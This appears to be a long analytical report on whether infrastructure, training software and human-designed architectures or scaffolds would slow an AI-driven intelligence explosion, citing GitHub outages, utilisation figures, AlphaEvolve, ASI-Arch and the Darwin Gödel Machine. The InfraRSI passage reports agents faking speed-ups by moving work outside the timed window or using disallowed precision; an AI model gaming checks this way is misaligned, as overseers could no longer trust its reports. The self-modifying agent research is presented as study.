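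Interfaces designed for people can also work well for AI. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared ways of connecting agents to office software. The agents that did best, in both quality and cost, had only a shell, the text command line that programmers have used since the 1970s. Agents that wrote code against a list of approved tools used no more tokens than agents that made ordinary tool calls, but they still did worse than the shell users. One likely reason is that models have had more practice with the shell. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that a model that has learned an interface during training doesn't need to look up the documentation. New interfaces lack this advantage until models have trained on them.

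Anyone who owns an interface can easily repair it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that at first loaded every external tool description into every request, which took up as much as 40% of the context before the user had typed anything. After its developers added a search tool, the starting share fell to almost nothing.

But not every developer has adopted the remedy. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), published nine months after Anthropic described it, found that four agent programs, including Claude Code, sent all 44 of GitHub's tool descriptions with every request. The measurement may overstate the problem because it was made through a proxy (a program that relays traffic), and the cost study above found that Claude Code sends about 17,000 extra tokens of descriptions per turn when it detects one. Still, the delay in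 adopting a known fix suggests that developers find the extra tokens tolerable.

A lab could go further and have its agents communicate without text. A language model represents what it has read as large arrays of numbers, and one agent could in principle pass these to another, which would then have less to read. This requires access to the inside of both models and usually extra training to translate between them. A lab has this access to its own models, but two companies whose agents did business with each other would need a common standard for internal states that change with every new model.

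### Replacing the internet's protocols

*Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) argues that the internet itself is too slow for agents. It predicts trillions of agents that find each other, negotiate and move between servers, sometimes every few seconds. The domain name system, which translates a name such as a website's into a numerical address, can't keep up. Large providers pass on a change of address within seconds, but some smaller ones keep the old address for up to a day. Security certificates, which prove a server's identity, can be issued in seconds, but getting the whole internet to stop trusting one takes far longer. That delay is dangerous if someone has hijacked the agent that holds the certificate.

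The paper compares three responses: upgrading the existing systems, switching to a new registry built for agents, or combining the two in stages. Its main precedent is dial-up internet. Telephone lines were the obvious way to connect people because they already reached most homes, but dial-up carried at most 56 kilobits per second, and broadband had to replace it. Raskar and colleagues want an index of agents that updates in under a second and can prove what each agent is able to do.

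Much of this depends on a forecast of how many agents there will be and how often they will move. It also concerns agents that belong to strangers, whereas a lab's research agents mostly work with each other inside the lab's own data centres, where the lab can run its own directory and withdraw an agent's permissions immediately. Even if the public internet were unusable for agents, these agents could still train models.

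In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) worry more about standards being fixed too early. Robots, vehicles and medical devices stay in service for years or decades, while models and tool interfaces change within days or weeks, so a device could be stuck with an outdated interface for most of its life. They recommend the design they credit for the internet's longevity, with a simple common core, open standards, and separate layers that engineers can replace without disturbing the rest. They also warn against letting one company's protocol become universal before anyone understands what agents need.

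Both papers agree that a protocol is very hard to replace once it is used everywhere. O'Reilly's example is SMTP, the 1982 email protocol, which has outlasted many competitors. Even a necessary replacement can be slow. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people, so in the 1990s engineers specified version 6, which allows 2¹²⁸. By 2025, according to Raskar and colleagues, version 6 carried only about 44% of traffic.

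IPv4 and IPv6 are not directly compatible, which explains much of the slow move to IPv6. An organisation that adopts IPv6 still needs IPv4 to reach everyone who hasn't, so moving early brings extra work and little benefit. Old code, security rules and monitoring tools are also built for IPv4 addresses. More intelligent engineers at one company couldn't change this and would face the same incentives.

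But the internet kept growing during the slow migration. Providers got around the shortage by letting many customers share one address, and billions of phones came online. A standard can be nearly impossible to replace and still cause little delay if people can build around it. MCP is itself such a workaround, since it gives agents a common way to use existing services without anyone having to rebuild them.

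### Who controls both ends

The speed of a change to an interface depends mainly on how many parties have to make it. A lab controls both ends of most interfaces its research runs through, including those between its agents, its experiment records and its job scheduler, so it can change both sides on the same afternoon and undo the change if something breaks. OpenAI took two months to rebuild the connection between its servers and its coding agents, even though it also sells that service to customers.

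Google developed QUIC, a faster way of carrying web traffic, and could use it early because the company made both the Chrome browser and the servers at the other end. But as Morabito and Tatipamula point out, turning QUIC into a standard for the whole internet then took years and a significant redesign.

Banks, hospitals and public agencies are usually in the second position. A hospital can't change the format of its patient records alone if laboratories, insurers and other hospitals have to read the records. AI can write the software for the new format, and perhaps a translator that keeps the old one working, but the other parties still have to agree to the change. The third premise is plausible for interfaces like these, but much weaker for the interfaces inside a lab, which the development loop uses most.

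### GitHub under the load of agents

A lab still relies on some shared services, and GitHub is the best-documented case of agents straining one. In April, GitHub (2026) wrote that it had begun in October 2025 to carry out a plan to increase capacity tenfold, but by February had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. The main reason it gave was the rapid growth of work by agents since December. By September, agents were writing the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project), up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes (2026).

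Commits, or recorded code changes, are growing steeply by any count, but the published figures are inconsistent. *GitHub Outage* (2026) quotes GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, as saying that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. Sunehag cites a GitHub figure of 7.38 billion for September, more than five times as many as a year earlier. That implies well over a billion commits in September 2025, yet GitHub's *Octoverse* report for 2025 gives a monthly record of nearly 100 million. GitHub presumably counted different things, so only the growth within each series is informative.

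Heavy use by agents does not fully explain every outage. In April, GitHub apologised for two incidents. One was a software fault that undid earlier changes in 658 projects, and the other was an overload of its search system, probably caused by an attack.

August is better evidence. GitHub (2026), in its availability report for that month, describes five incidents, of which two began with faults at outside providers. The other three were failures of capacity:

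- On August 6, a routine update briefly took some servers out of use. The rest were already close to their limit, and automated jobs such as software tests failed or stalled for much of the next 10 hours and 42 minutes.
- On August 17, a new peak in traffic overloaded one data centre. Logins, pull requests and many other services suffered for 7 hours and 35 minutes.
- On August 26, a burst of activity overwhelmed a database, delaying automated jobs for 2 hours and 50 minutes. GitHub admitted that shared systems had "not kept up" with growth.

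Together these lasted about 21 hours, or just under 3% of the month. Not all work on GitHub stopped during them, and even if it had, the loss would have been small compared with the doubling of the service's load in four months. An outage can set a team back by more time than it lasts if it interrupts something urgent, but outages like these would not prevent an acceleration.

The causes were partly hardware and partly design. GitHub needed 160 petabytes of extra storage and 4 million more CPU cores (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*), both of which count as compute. But in two of the August incidents, faulty software kept retrying failed requests, which worsened the overload or delayed the recovery. On August 17, one component also failed to expand automatically. Better design recovered a good deal of capacity without new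 machines. By cleaning up its database queries, GitHub eliminated about 59,000 seconds of wasted database work per hour, equivalent to more than 16 database processes running constantly.

So far, GitHub has expanded its shared infrastructure roughly as fast as agents' use of it has grown, with some disruptions. It could do this because one company owns the whole service. A comparable increase in load would be harder to absorb on a system with hundreds of owners.

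### Adoption in the wider economy

Most of the economy runs on systems of that second kind, along with rules and habits that are harder to change than software. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to establish safety.

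They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent either. They think the next question is whether trials themselves could become faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, agrees but makes the fair objection that organisations in a hurry may remove controls they later wish they had kept. For example, an approval step that looks like habit may catch a fatal error.

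The opposing view is that superintelligent AI will overcome these obstacles and compress a century of progress into a few years. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and object that it often ignores institutions altogether. A better version would start from how people worked around the shortage of internet addresses. AI makes replacing old software much cheaper, and an agent can often use an old system through the same screens as a person. New companies can also build around AI from the start and compete with those that can't change. This argument works well for a bank's forty-year-old software but less well for a clinical trial, where a new company needs the same permission as an old one and side effects take just as long to appear.

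Neither side's argument gives much support to the claim that interfaces would bottleneck an intelligence explosion. Hospitals and banks could take decades to adopt AI while a lab's models kept improving every month. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet automate AI research, but they base that doubt on their first tests of open-ended research, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

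The wider economy could still slow the labs down by limiting their revenue. AI companies pay for chips partly out of what customers spend, and customers who can't connect AI to their old systems will presumably spend less. The companies would then buy fewer chips, which would matter for an intelligence explosion that needs ever more hardware, but much less for a software intelligence explosion.

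## Training and serving software

The infrastructure claim's third premise is that people and AI can't improve infrastructure as fast as the AI that uses it improves. This premise should be weakest for training and serving software, because a lab can rewrite its own without anyone's permission. This software also matters more than interfaces do, because it determines how much useful work a lab gets from its chips.

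### What the software does

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Reflection AI's training software in unusual detail. The company trained Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs over 21.9 days. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token.

No chip has enough memory to train a model that size, so the software splits the work in several ways at once. Groups of chips train on different pieces of text. Within a group, each chip holds some of the model's "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so Reflection put those that exchange the most in the same rack, where connections are more than ten times as fast as those between racks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), picking machines at random on a cluster of 512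 GPUs can make training two to three times slower.

Other parts of the software load the training text in advance, assign jobs to machines, and save checkpoints, complete copies of a run's state from which training can restart after a failure. Kernels, the lowest level of the software, carry out individual operations on the chip. Kernels can interfere with each other. One of Beam's kernels occupied so much of each GPU that data transfers had to wait, and replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%.

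Serving software runs finished models and groups requests so that a chip can handle many at once. In an intelligence explosion, the AI researchers would run on this software, so a lab that improved it could run more of them on the same chips.

### How much of the hardware's capacity is lost

Engineers measure the loss by hardware utilisation (their term is model FLOPs utilisation), which compares the arithmetic the model needs with the most the chips could do in the same time:

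utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Beam therefore needed about 140 billion operations per token. A GB300 can perform 2,250 trillion a second in the 16-bit number format that Reflection mainly used, so it could process at most about 16,000 tokens per second. Beam's steady utilisation was 21%, or about 3,400 tokens per second.

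The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). But 21% isn't unusual. *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports an average of 21% for a smaller Italian training run, with a peak of 31%.

Beam's utilisation fell to 7.7% in a later stage of training, in which the model learned to handle very long texts. That figure exaggerates the waste because Reflection's formula leaves out the arithmetic for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention made up about 2% of the arithmetic in the main run, but its share grows with the length of the text.

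Serving software also wastes chip capacity. When a model writes text, its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read the parameters from memory. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) found that two popular serving programs used at most half of an H100's memory speed when running a small model. The programs split each pass through the model into about a hundred kernels, and the chip did nothing useful while each kernel started up and shut down.

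### Interruptions

Utilisation covers only the time when a run is making progress. Beam's run had to recover from failures 103 times, or about five times a day. The software typically needed 9.7 minutes to detect the failure, restart and complete a training step, then another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of full speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it fully recovered. Excluding 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work, the run took 20.2 days and lost 3.3 of them to failures, restarts and repeated steps.

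Many of the failures began with hardware, such as power faults and broken network cards, but software made some of them worse. Because of a bug in Nvidia's communication library, a broken network card left the job hanging instead of crashing it, so the machines sat idle until a timer ran out. Reflection's engineers used a workaround until Nvidia fixed the bug in the library's next version.

Reflection saved its other repairs, including better detection of faulty machines and a different checkpoint schedule, for a planned restart before the last fifth of the run. The share of time spent on lasting progress rose from 73% to 92%, so the company removed most of this loss within a single three-week run.

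### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Reinforcement learning wastes chips in a different way. In this stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes successful behaviour more likely. *RollPacker* (2025) found that three quarters of the attempts were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000. If the software waits for the whole batch, chips that finish early sit idle.

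A few slow answers can take up much of the generation time. In one setting in *BatchGen* (2026), 16 GPUs generated 256 answers, and the last eight or fewer accounted for 30–80% of the generation time. *TAILROLL* (2026) found that generating answers took 50–76% of each training step and that the chips were idle for 17–57% of that generation time. Multiplying the two low figures together, and then the two high ones, gives an idle share of about 9–43% of the whole step. Eliminating this idle time would make training 1.1 to 1.8 times as fast. Chips still generating answers also become less efficient as fewer answers remain in the batch. In one set-up, *TIDE* (2026) found that this inefficiency wasted 8.4% of all GPU time, not counting the idle chips.

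When a model is learning to act as an agent, GPUs also have to wait for slow tools. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that this waiting can take up over half of the total time, which extends Dean's argument about slow tools to training. Adding GPUs can even make training slower. In *RL in the Wild* (2025), training on mathematics problems took 301 seconds with 32 GPUs but 449 seconds with 128, because the GPUs spent more time communicating.

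Most of these papers present a remedy for the waste they measure, so their figures probably overstate the loss at a lab with up-to-date software. Reflection avoided much of the waiting by running training and generation at the same time on separate chips. It used about 10,500 chips in total, with roughly four or five generating attempts for each one used for training. The drawback is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

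Reflection also ran into a limit of human-built software. Its agents needed new test environments faster than Kubernetes, the standard program for managing containers, could create them on one cluster. The company spread the work over more than 20 clusters and wrote a program to divide the requests among them, without redesigning Kubernetes.

### The most that perfect software could add

If a training run has a utilisation of 40%, perfect software would raise it to 100%, giving 2.5 times as much useful computation on the same chips. Even this limit is generous, because *LLMQ* (2025) found that one type of Nvidia GPU reached only 75% of its advertised speed on a single large matrix multiplication, the task that suits it best. If 75% is the real maximum, the possible gain falls to about 1.9 times.

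The limit assumes that the number format and the amount of arithmetic stay the same. Chips work faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, but using them may make the model worse. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak, and by that measure utilisation could in principle exceed 100%. A better algorithm can also produce an equally good model with less arithmetic, but that counts as algorithmic progress.

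The 2.5-fold gain from perfect software is small compared with recent growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year. With better chips and higher spending, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The table shows how long this progress takes to match the gain from perfect software.

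| Starting utilisation | Gain from perfect software | Algorithms improving 3× a year | Algorithms improving 6× a year | Effective compute growing 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5× | 10 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 21% (Beam, steady) | 4.8× | 17 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 15% (Beam, with restarts and lost time) | 6.7× | 21 months | 13 months | 10 months |

In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed, so only the two columns for algorithms apply. At recent rates of progress, imperfect training software puts a lab six months to two years behind where it would be with perfect software. This delay is substantial but wouldn't stop an acceleration.

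The loss could grow, however. Utilisation was about twice as high for Llama 3.1 as for Beam, which ran on newer chips and uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Faster chips are harder to use fully, and they need new kernels. While moving to its newest chips, Reflection found an error in a widely used, human-built attention kernel and changed Beam's architecture to avoid it. Its experiments showed no loss of quality from the change.

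The third premise holds only if losses like these grow faster than people and AI can repair them, and AI already does some of the repairs. Even if utilisation halved every two years, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would shrink only to about 2.1-fold.

### What AI has improved so far

The 1% cut in Gemini's training time was one of several improvements that AlphaEvolve made at Google. In 2025, Google DeepMind also reported that the agent had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which had been recovering 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity for over a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, by up to 32.5%. Optimising a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

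According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, the agent had become a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days, it found better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna gained much more than Google's 1%, probably in part because Google's engineers had already spent years tuning their software.

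OpenAI reports larger gains in serving. According to *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run it, and this and related kernel work cut serving costs by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a smaller model that guesses the next few tokens for the main one to check. This made text generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains don't overlap, OpenAI can serve about 1.4 times as much text for the same money. The company doesn't estimate how much its engineers would have achieved without the model.

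Tian, Mei and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *InfraRSI*. Their agent changed the settings and code of four training set-ups, each on 8 or 16 GPUs. Training became 1.83 times as fast on average, and mean utilisation rose from 17.4% to 30.0%. The least efficient set-up, which started at 6.4% utilisation, gained the most and became 2.75 times as fast. The most efficient one, which started at 29.3%, became 1.55 times as fast. In tests on one of the models, a complete search used about seven GPU-hours, or less than an hour on eight GPUs.

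The agent needed those experiments because language models' predictions of which changes would help correlated negatively with the measured speed-ups. For one setting, the model predicted a 2% gain and the measured gain was 55%. Some changes produced false speed-ups by moving work outside the timed period or by using lower numerical precision than the rules allowed. Without strict checks on its results, an agent could make training worse while reporting progress.

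The best settings also differ between chips. Splitting a model's matrices across two chips made training 24% faster on one type of Nvidia GPU but 4% slower on another. A lab therefore has to repeat some of this work for each new generation of hardware, though results from other types of chip can help. On one model, the agent reached a speed-up of 1.82 times with access to such results and 1.70 times without them.

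### Anthropic's training-speed test

The largest speedups come from a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Data Science Dojo reports nearly 70 times for the later Mythos 5.

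A tuned frontier run can't speed up this much. At 40% utilisation, a 52-fold gain would require the chips to run at more than 20 times their maximum speed. The test program must therefore have started below 2% utilisation, unless Claude also found ways to reduce the arithmetic or use a faster number format.

Small programs often start out very inefficient. *Neurograf v1* (2026) explains that each training step of a 160-million-parameter model contains so little arithmetic that fixed overhead, such as starting kernels and moving data, takes up much of the time. Removing this overhead can greatly speed up a small program. In a frontier run, each step contains far more arithmetic, and engineers have usually removed the most obvious waste already.

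An agent can also test a small program repeatedly, but changes to a frontier training run are expensive to try, and a subtle numerical error may do damage that nobody notices for days. Before accepting a new kernel, Reflection compared the kernel's outputs with those of a trusted version, then trained models of different sizes to check that the results hadn't changed.

Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparisons between models, and with a skilled person, more informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, supports that caution. It reports that the company's recent models had passed the highest human scores on many automated tests of AI research, but that the company still saw no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress due to AI. The evaluation group METR tested Mythos 5.1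 for Anthropic and found it particularly impressive in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but suspected that Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research.

The test still counts against the third premise. Improving training software is the kind of work current AI does best, because the goal is clear and a timer gives immediate feedback. In under a year, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a skilled person to doing far better. Some of this ability should be useful even if the frontier run can't be sped up much, because labs also run many small experiments, presumably often with new code that nobody has had time to tune.

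### Whether infrastructure gains are fixed

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is improving this layer and lets engineers use their GPUs more fully. But in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he describes the results as "fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experimentation", meaning one-time gains. He expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential, because several kinds of friction grow as AI contributes more. For example, agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to be good at many things. Extra agents also tend to repeat each other's ideas.

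One reply is that each gain frees computing power for finding the next one. OpenAI similarly says that improvements at different layers compound. Tian and colleagues describe their agent as part of a self-improving loop because it saves verified results and uses them to start later searches.

Such gains compound, but only up to a limit. Suppose a lab starts at 40% utilisation and each round of improvements removes half the remaining waste. Utilisation rises to 70%, then 85%, then 92.5%. The first round makes training 75% faster, the second 21% and the third only 9%. After three rounds, training is 2.3 times as fast as it was at the start, and full utilisation would make it 2.5 times as fast. For an intelligence explosion, the gains from each round would have to hold steady or grow.

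The reply also assumes that computing power limits how soon the next infrastructure gain arrives. A lab with 10,000 GPUs can easily spare seven GPU-hours for a search like InfraRSI's, so freeing more computing power would hardly speed up the search. Testing changes at full scale takes far more GPU-hours, but even then, extra computing power can't raise utilisation above 100%.

The freed computing power is more valuable for other research, such as experiments on algorithms and architectures, which has no comparable limit nearby. A lab that doubles its utilisation can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. How much this speeds up its research depends on how far the research is limited by experiments rather than ideas.

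Lambert is therefore right that gains in utilisation are fixed, but this doesn't show that progress will be linear. If better algorithms are already making AI research accelerate, a 2.5-fold increase in useful computation will make the explosion happen sooner. Otherwise, it will give the lab several months of extra progress and then stop helping.

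## Hand-designed architectures and scaffolds

Better architectures could keep adding to AI progress long after training software reaches its limit. So if AI couldn't redesign architectures and scaffolds, the infrastructure claim's third premise would hold where it matters most.

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people produced every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025, that all scaffolding remains human-designed, and that no self-accelerating redesign has appeared. Experiments in self-improvement produce modest gains that level off after a cycle or two. Even in systems that evolve, people define what the search can change and how to score the results.

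Advocates of automated design start from a similar diagnosis. *AlphaGo moment for model architecture discovery*, the July 2025 paper that introduced the ASI-Arch system, describes the pace of AI research as "linearly bounded by human cognitive capacity" and proposes letting AI do the designing. The two sides disagree about whether AI can take over this work, which experiments can test.

### Choosing from a menu

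The first systems that automated architecture design could only choose among options that people had specified. In neural architecture search, which became popular after a 2016 paper by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, people list the permitted components and the ways of connecting them. A search program then assembles candidate architectures, trains them and looks for those that score best. It may find a combination that nobody has tried, but it can't add anything to the list.

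The Transformer appeared a year later. Its human inventors dropped the recurrent connections that most language models then relied on, so no search confined to recurrent networks could have found it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) classifies architecture search as weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns.

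### Language models as architects

In ASI-Arch, language models write new architectures as code instead of choosing from a menu. The revised paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), applies this to linear attention. With standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so long texts take much less computation. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model already combines standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention.

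Each round of the search has four steps:

1. A "Researcher" agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, four other good ones and relevant entries from a knowledge base that summarises about 100 human-written papers. It explains its idea for a new design and writes the code.
2. Further checks reject ideas that are too similar to old ones and code with obvious faults.
3. An "Engineer" agent trains a small version of the model, with 20 million parameters, on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and repairs the code.
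4. An "Analyzer" agent compares the result with related designs and records what probably made the difference.

People wrote the scoring rule, which is a simple average:

fitness = (loss score + benchmark score + judge's rating) / 3

The first two scores compare the candidate with DeltaNet, an earlier human-designed model, and level off as gains get large. The judge is a language model that rates qualities such as novelty and efficiency. The system also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the model has access to the text it should be predicting. This rule is sensible, but it would also discard a real breakthrough of that size.

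ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with these small models, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters and count 105 of them as state of the art. They then trained the top five at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what Reflection used to train Beam.

The resulting gain was small. The best design averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human-designed rival. The paper's headline claim, that the improvement over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's, compares gains of 0.97 and 0.34 points. On the six benchmarks the search had not used, the five designs gained only 0.29 points on average.

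A LessWrong commenter discussing *AlphaGo moment for model architecture discovery* suspected that the winners "just had good numbers due to random variation". The suspicion is reasonable, since the main results have no error margins and Gated DeltaNet, which is supposed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, mostly due to a single benchmark. But chance probably doesn't explain everything. All five designs predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet did, which is usually a steadier measure than multiple-choice questions. Design rules that the system drew from its best results also improved three other families of models by 0.14 to 2.05 points.

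Speed is a bigger problem. The five designs trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. In the same time on the same chips, DeltaNet could have trained on 21–48% more text, which might well have erased a one-point lead.

People also supplied most of the ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the components of every design to their origins. It attributed 52% to the human papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was only 6.6%. A knowledge base that GPT-5.5 compiled did about as well over the first 120 results, so people weren't needed to compile it, but it still drew on human research.

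The human-designed pipeline made a large difference as well. Given the same language model and 120 attempts, ASI-Arch produced a usable design 37% of the time, compared with 8% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary program.

Work in 2026 has broadened the approach. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) lets the AI redesign training data and training algorithms as well as architectures, and *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) varies how the agents are organised, whereas earlier systems used a fixed pipeline. But for architectures, both projects again chose linear attention, a field people had started by 2020, with clear baselines and tests that need little compute.

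### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Scaffolds are easier to redesign than architectures because testing a new scaffold doesn't require training a model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent access to its own source code. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose weights stayed fixed. It started with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files.

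In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few descendants. Another model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent adds this improvement to its own code, and the resulting child takes a coding test. Children join the archive if they can still edit code, which only about half could do.

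After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so most of the money probably went on testing changes rather than devising them.

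The agent learned to view only part of a file, to replace a single passage, to try again if it had changed only tests, and to write several solutions and have a model choose among them. Programmers had already achieved a similar result. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, solved 51% of the same tasks with the same model. The details still mattered a lot. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that two versions of the agent both tried to make editing more precise, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

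The experiment also shows how much of the gain came from the agent getting better at improving itself, which is the step Good's argument depends on. When the original agent made all the changes, the best score was 39%, a gain of 19 points out of the full system's 30. The other 11 points came when the agent making the changes also improved, although the full system cost about twice as much to run. Without the archive, when each agent could build only on the latest version, the score reached just 23%.

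Changing the model sometimes raised scores more than changing the scaffold. On Polyglot, switching the original agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score from 14.2% to 35.6%, a larger gain than 80 rounds of redesign had achieved. With Claude, the redesigned scaffold added only 1.2 points. On SWE-bench, by contrast, the redesigned scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%. Evidently, some scaffold improvements still help when the model changes, while others only make up for one model's weaknesses.

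Researchers have since handed over some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent rewrite the procedure that generates its modifications, within the same kind of archive-based search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides the search by how well an agent's descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses records from other lineages to plan changes, which requires no extra tests. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, the evaluators in the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolve along with the agents.

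*Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) questions whether scaffolds are the right thing to redesign. Its agents keep a simple hand-designed scaffold and build up shared knowledge instead. Using Claude Haiku, a small model, they solved more tasks on Polyglot and SWE-bench Pro than the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, at a lower reported cost. If adding knowledge helps more than redesigning the scaffold, the scaffold wasn't holding these agents back much.

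A loop that improves only the scaffold should eventually saturate, as Ord argues, because the model inside stays the same. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, accepts that there is a ceiling but thinks progress towards it could be uneven. A new tool can widen the range of changes an agent can make next, so gains needn't shrink with every round. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test this but hasn't run it.

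### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same kind of trial and error to training a small language model. His program, autoresearch, lets an agent edit a single file of training code. The agent can't change the data preparation or the evaluation, or install new software (techntrek, 2026). Its only goal is to reduce the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Each run lasts five minutes, so the agent completes about 100 in a night.

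Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%.

*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes another session, which lasted 10.5 hours and improved the score by 2.82%. The agent noticed that one group of parameters lacked regularisation, which skilled researchers had missed while maintaining the code for months. Regularisation is a standard technique for keeping parameters from fitting the training data too closely. But the biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Smaller batches allow more updates in a five-minute run, so the change may be much less useful in a weeks-long one.

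### What people still decide

| System | What the AI can change | What people fixed | Score it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | Choice and arrangement of components | List of components, search method | Usually accuracy or loss |
| ASI-Arch | Code of the architecture | Field of research, pipeline, test sizes, 10% rule | Average of loss, benchmarks and a model's rating |
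| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Model, archive, choice of parents | Share of coding tasks solved |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for making changes | Archive-based search | Results on the chosen tasks |
| Autoresearch | One file of training code | Data, software packages, evaluation, five-minute limit | Bits per byte of unseen text |

El Louadi is right that people set the boundaries of these searches and chose what to optimise. But the claim that all scaffolding remains human-designed was already out of date when it was made, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had appeared six months earlier. That system also kept improving well beyond a cycle or two. El Louadi's argument has held up better on the stricter test of whether each redesign speeds up the next. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang wrote in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly improved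 its own capacity to improve.

A human-written score doesn't necessarily slow the loop, though. Karpathy chose a measure once, and the agent then used it 700 times without his input. The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much human work each pass requires, and autoresearch requires almost none. People would have to step in again when a benchmark became too easy or stopped measuring anything useful. That could cause a serious delay if good benchmarks take months to build, but AI can also help write new ones.

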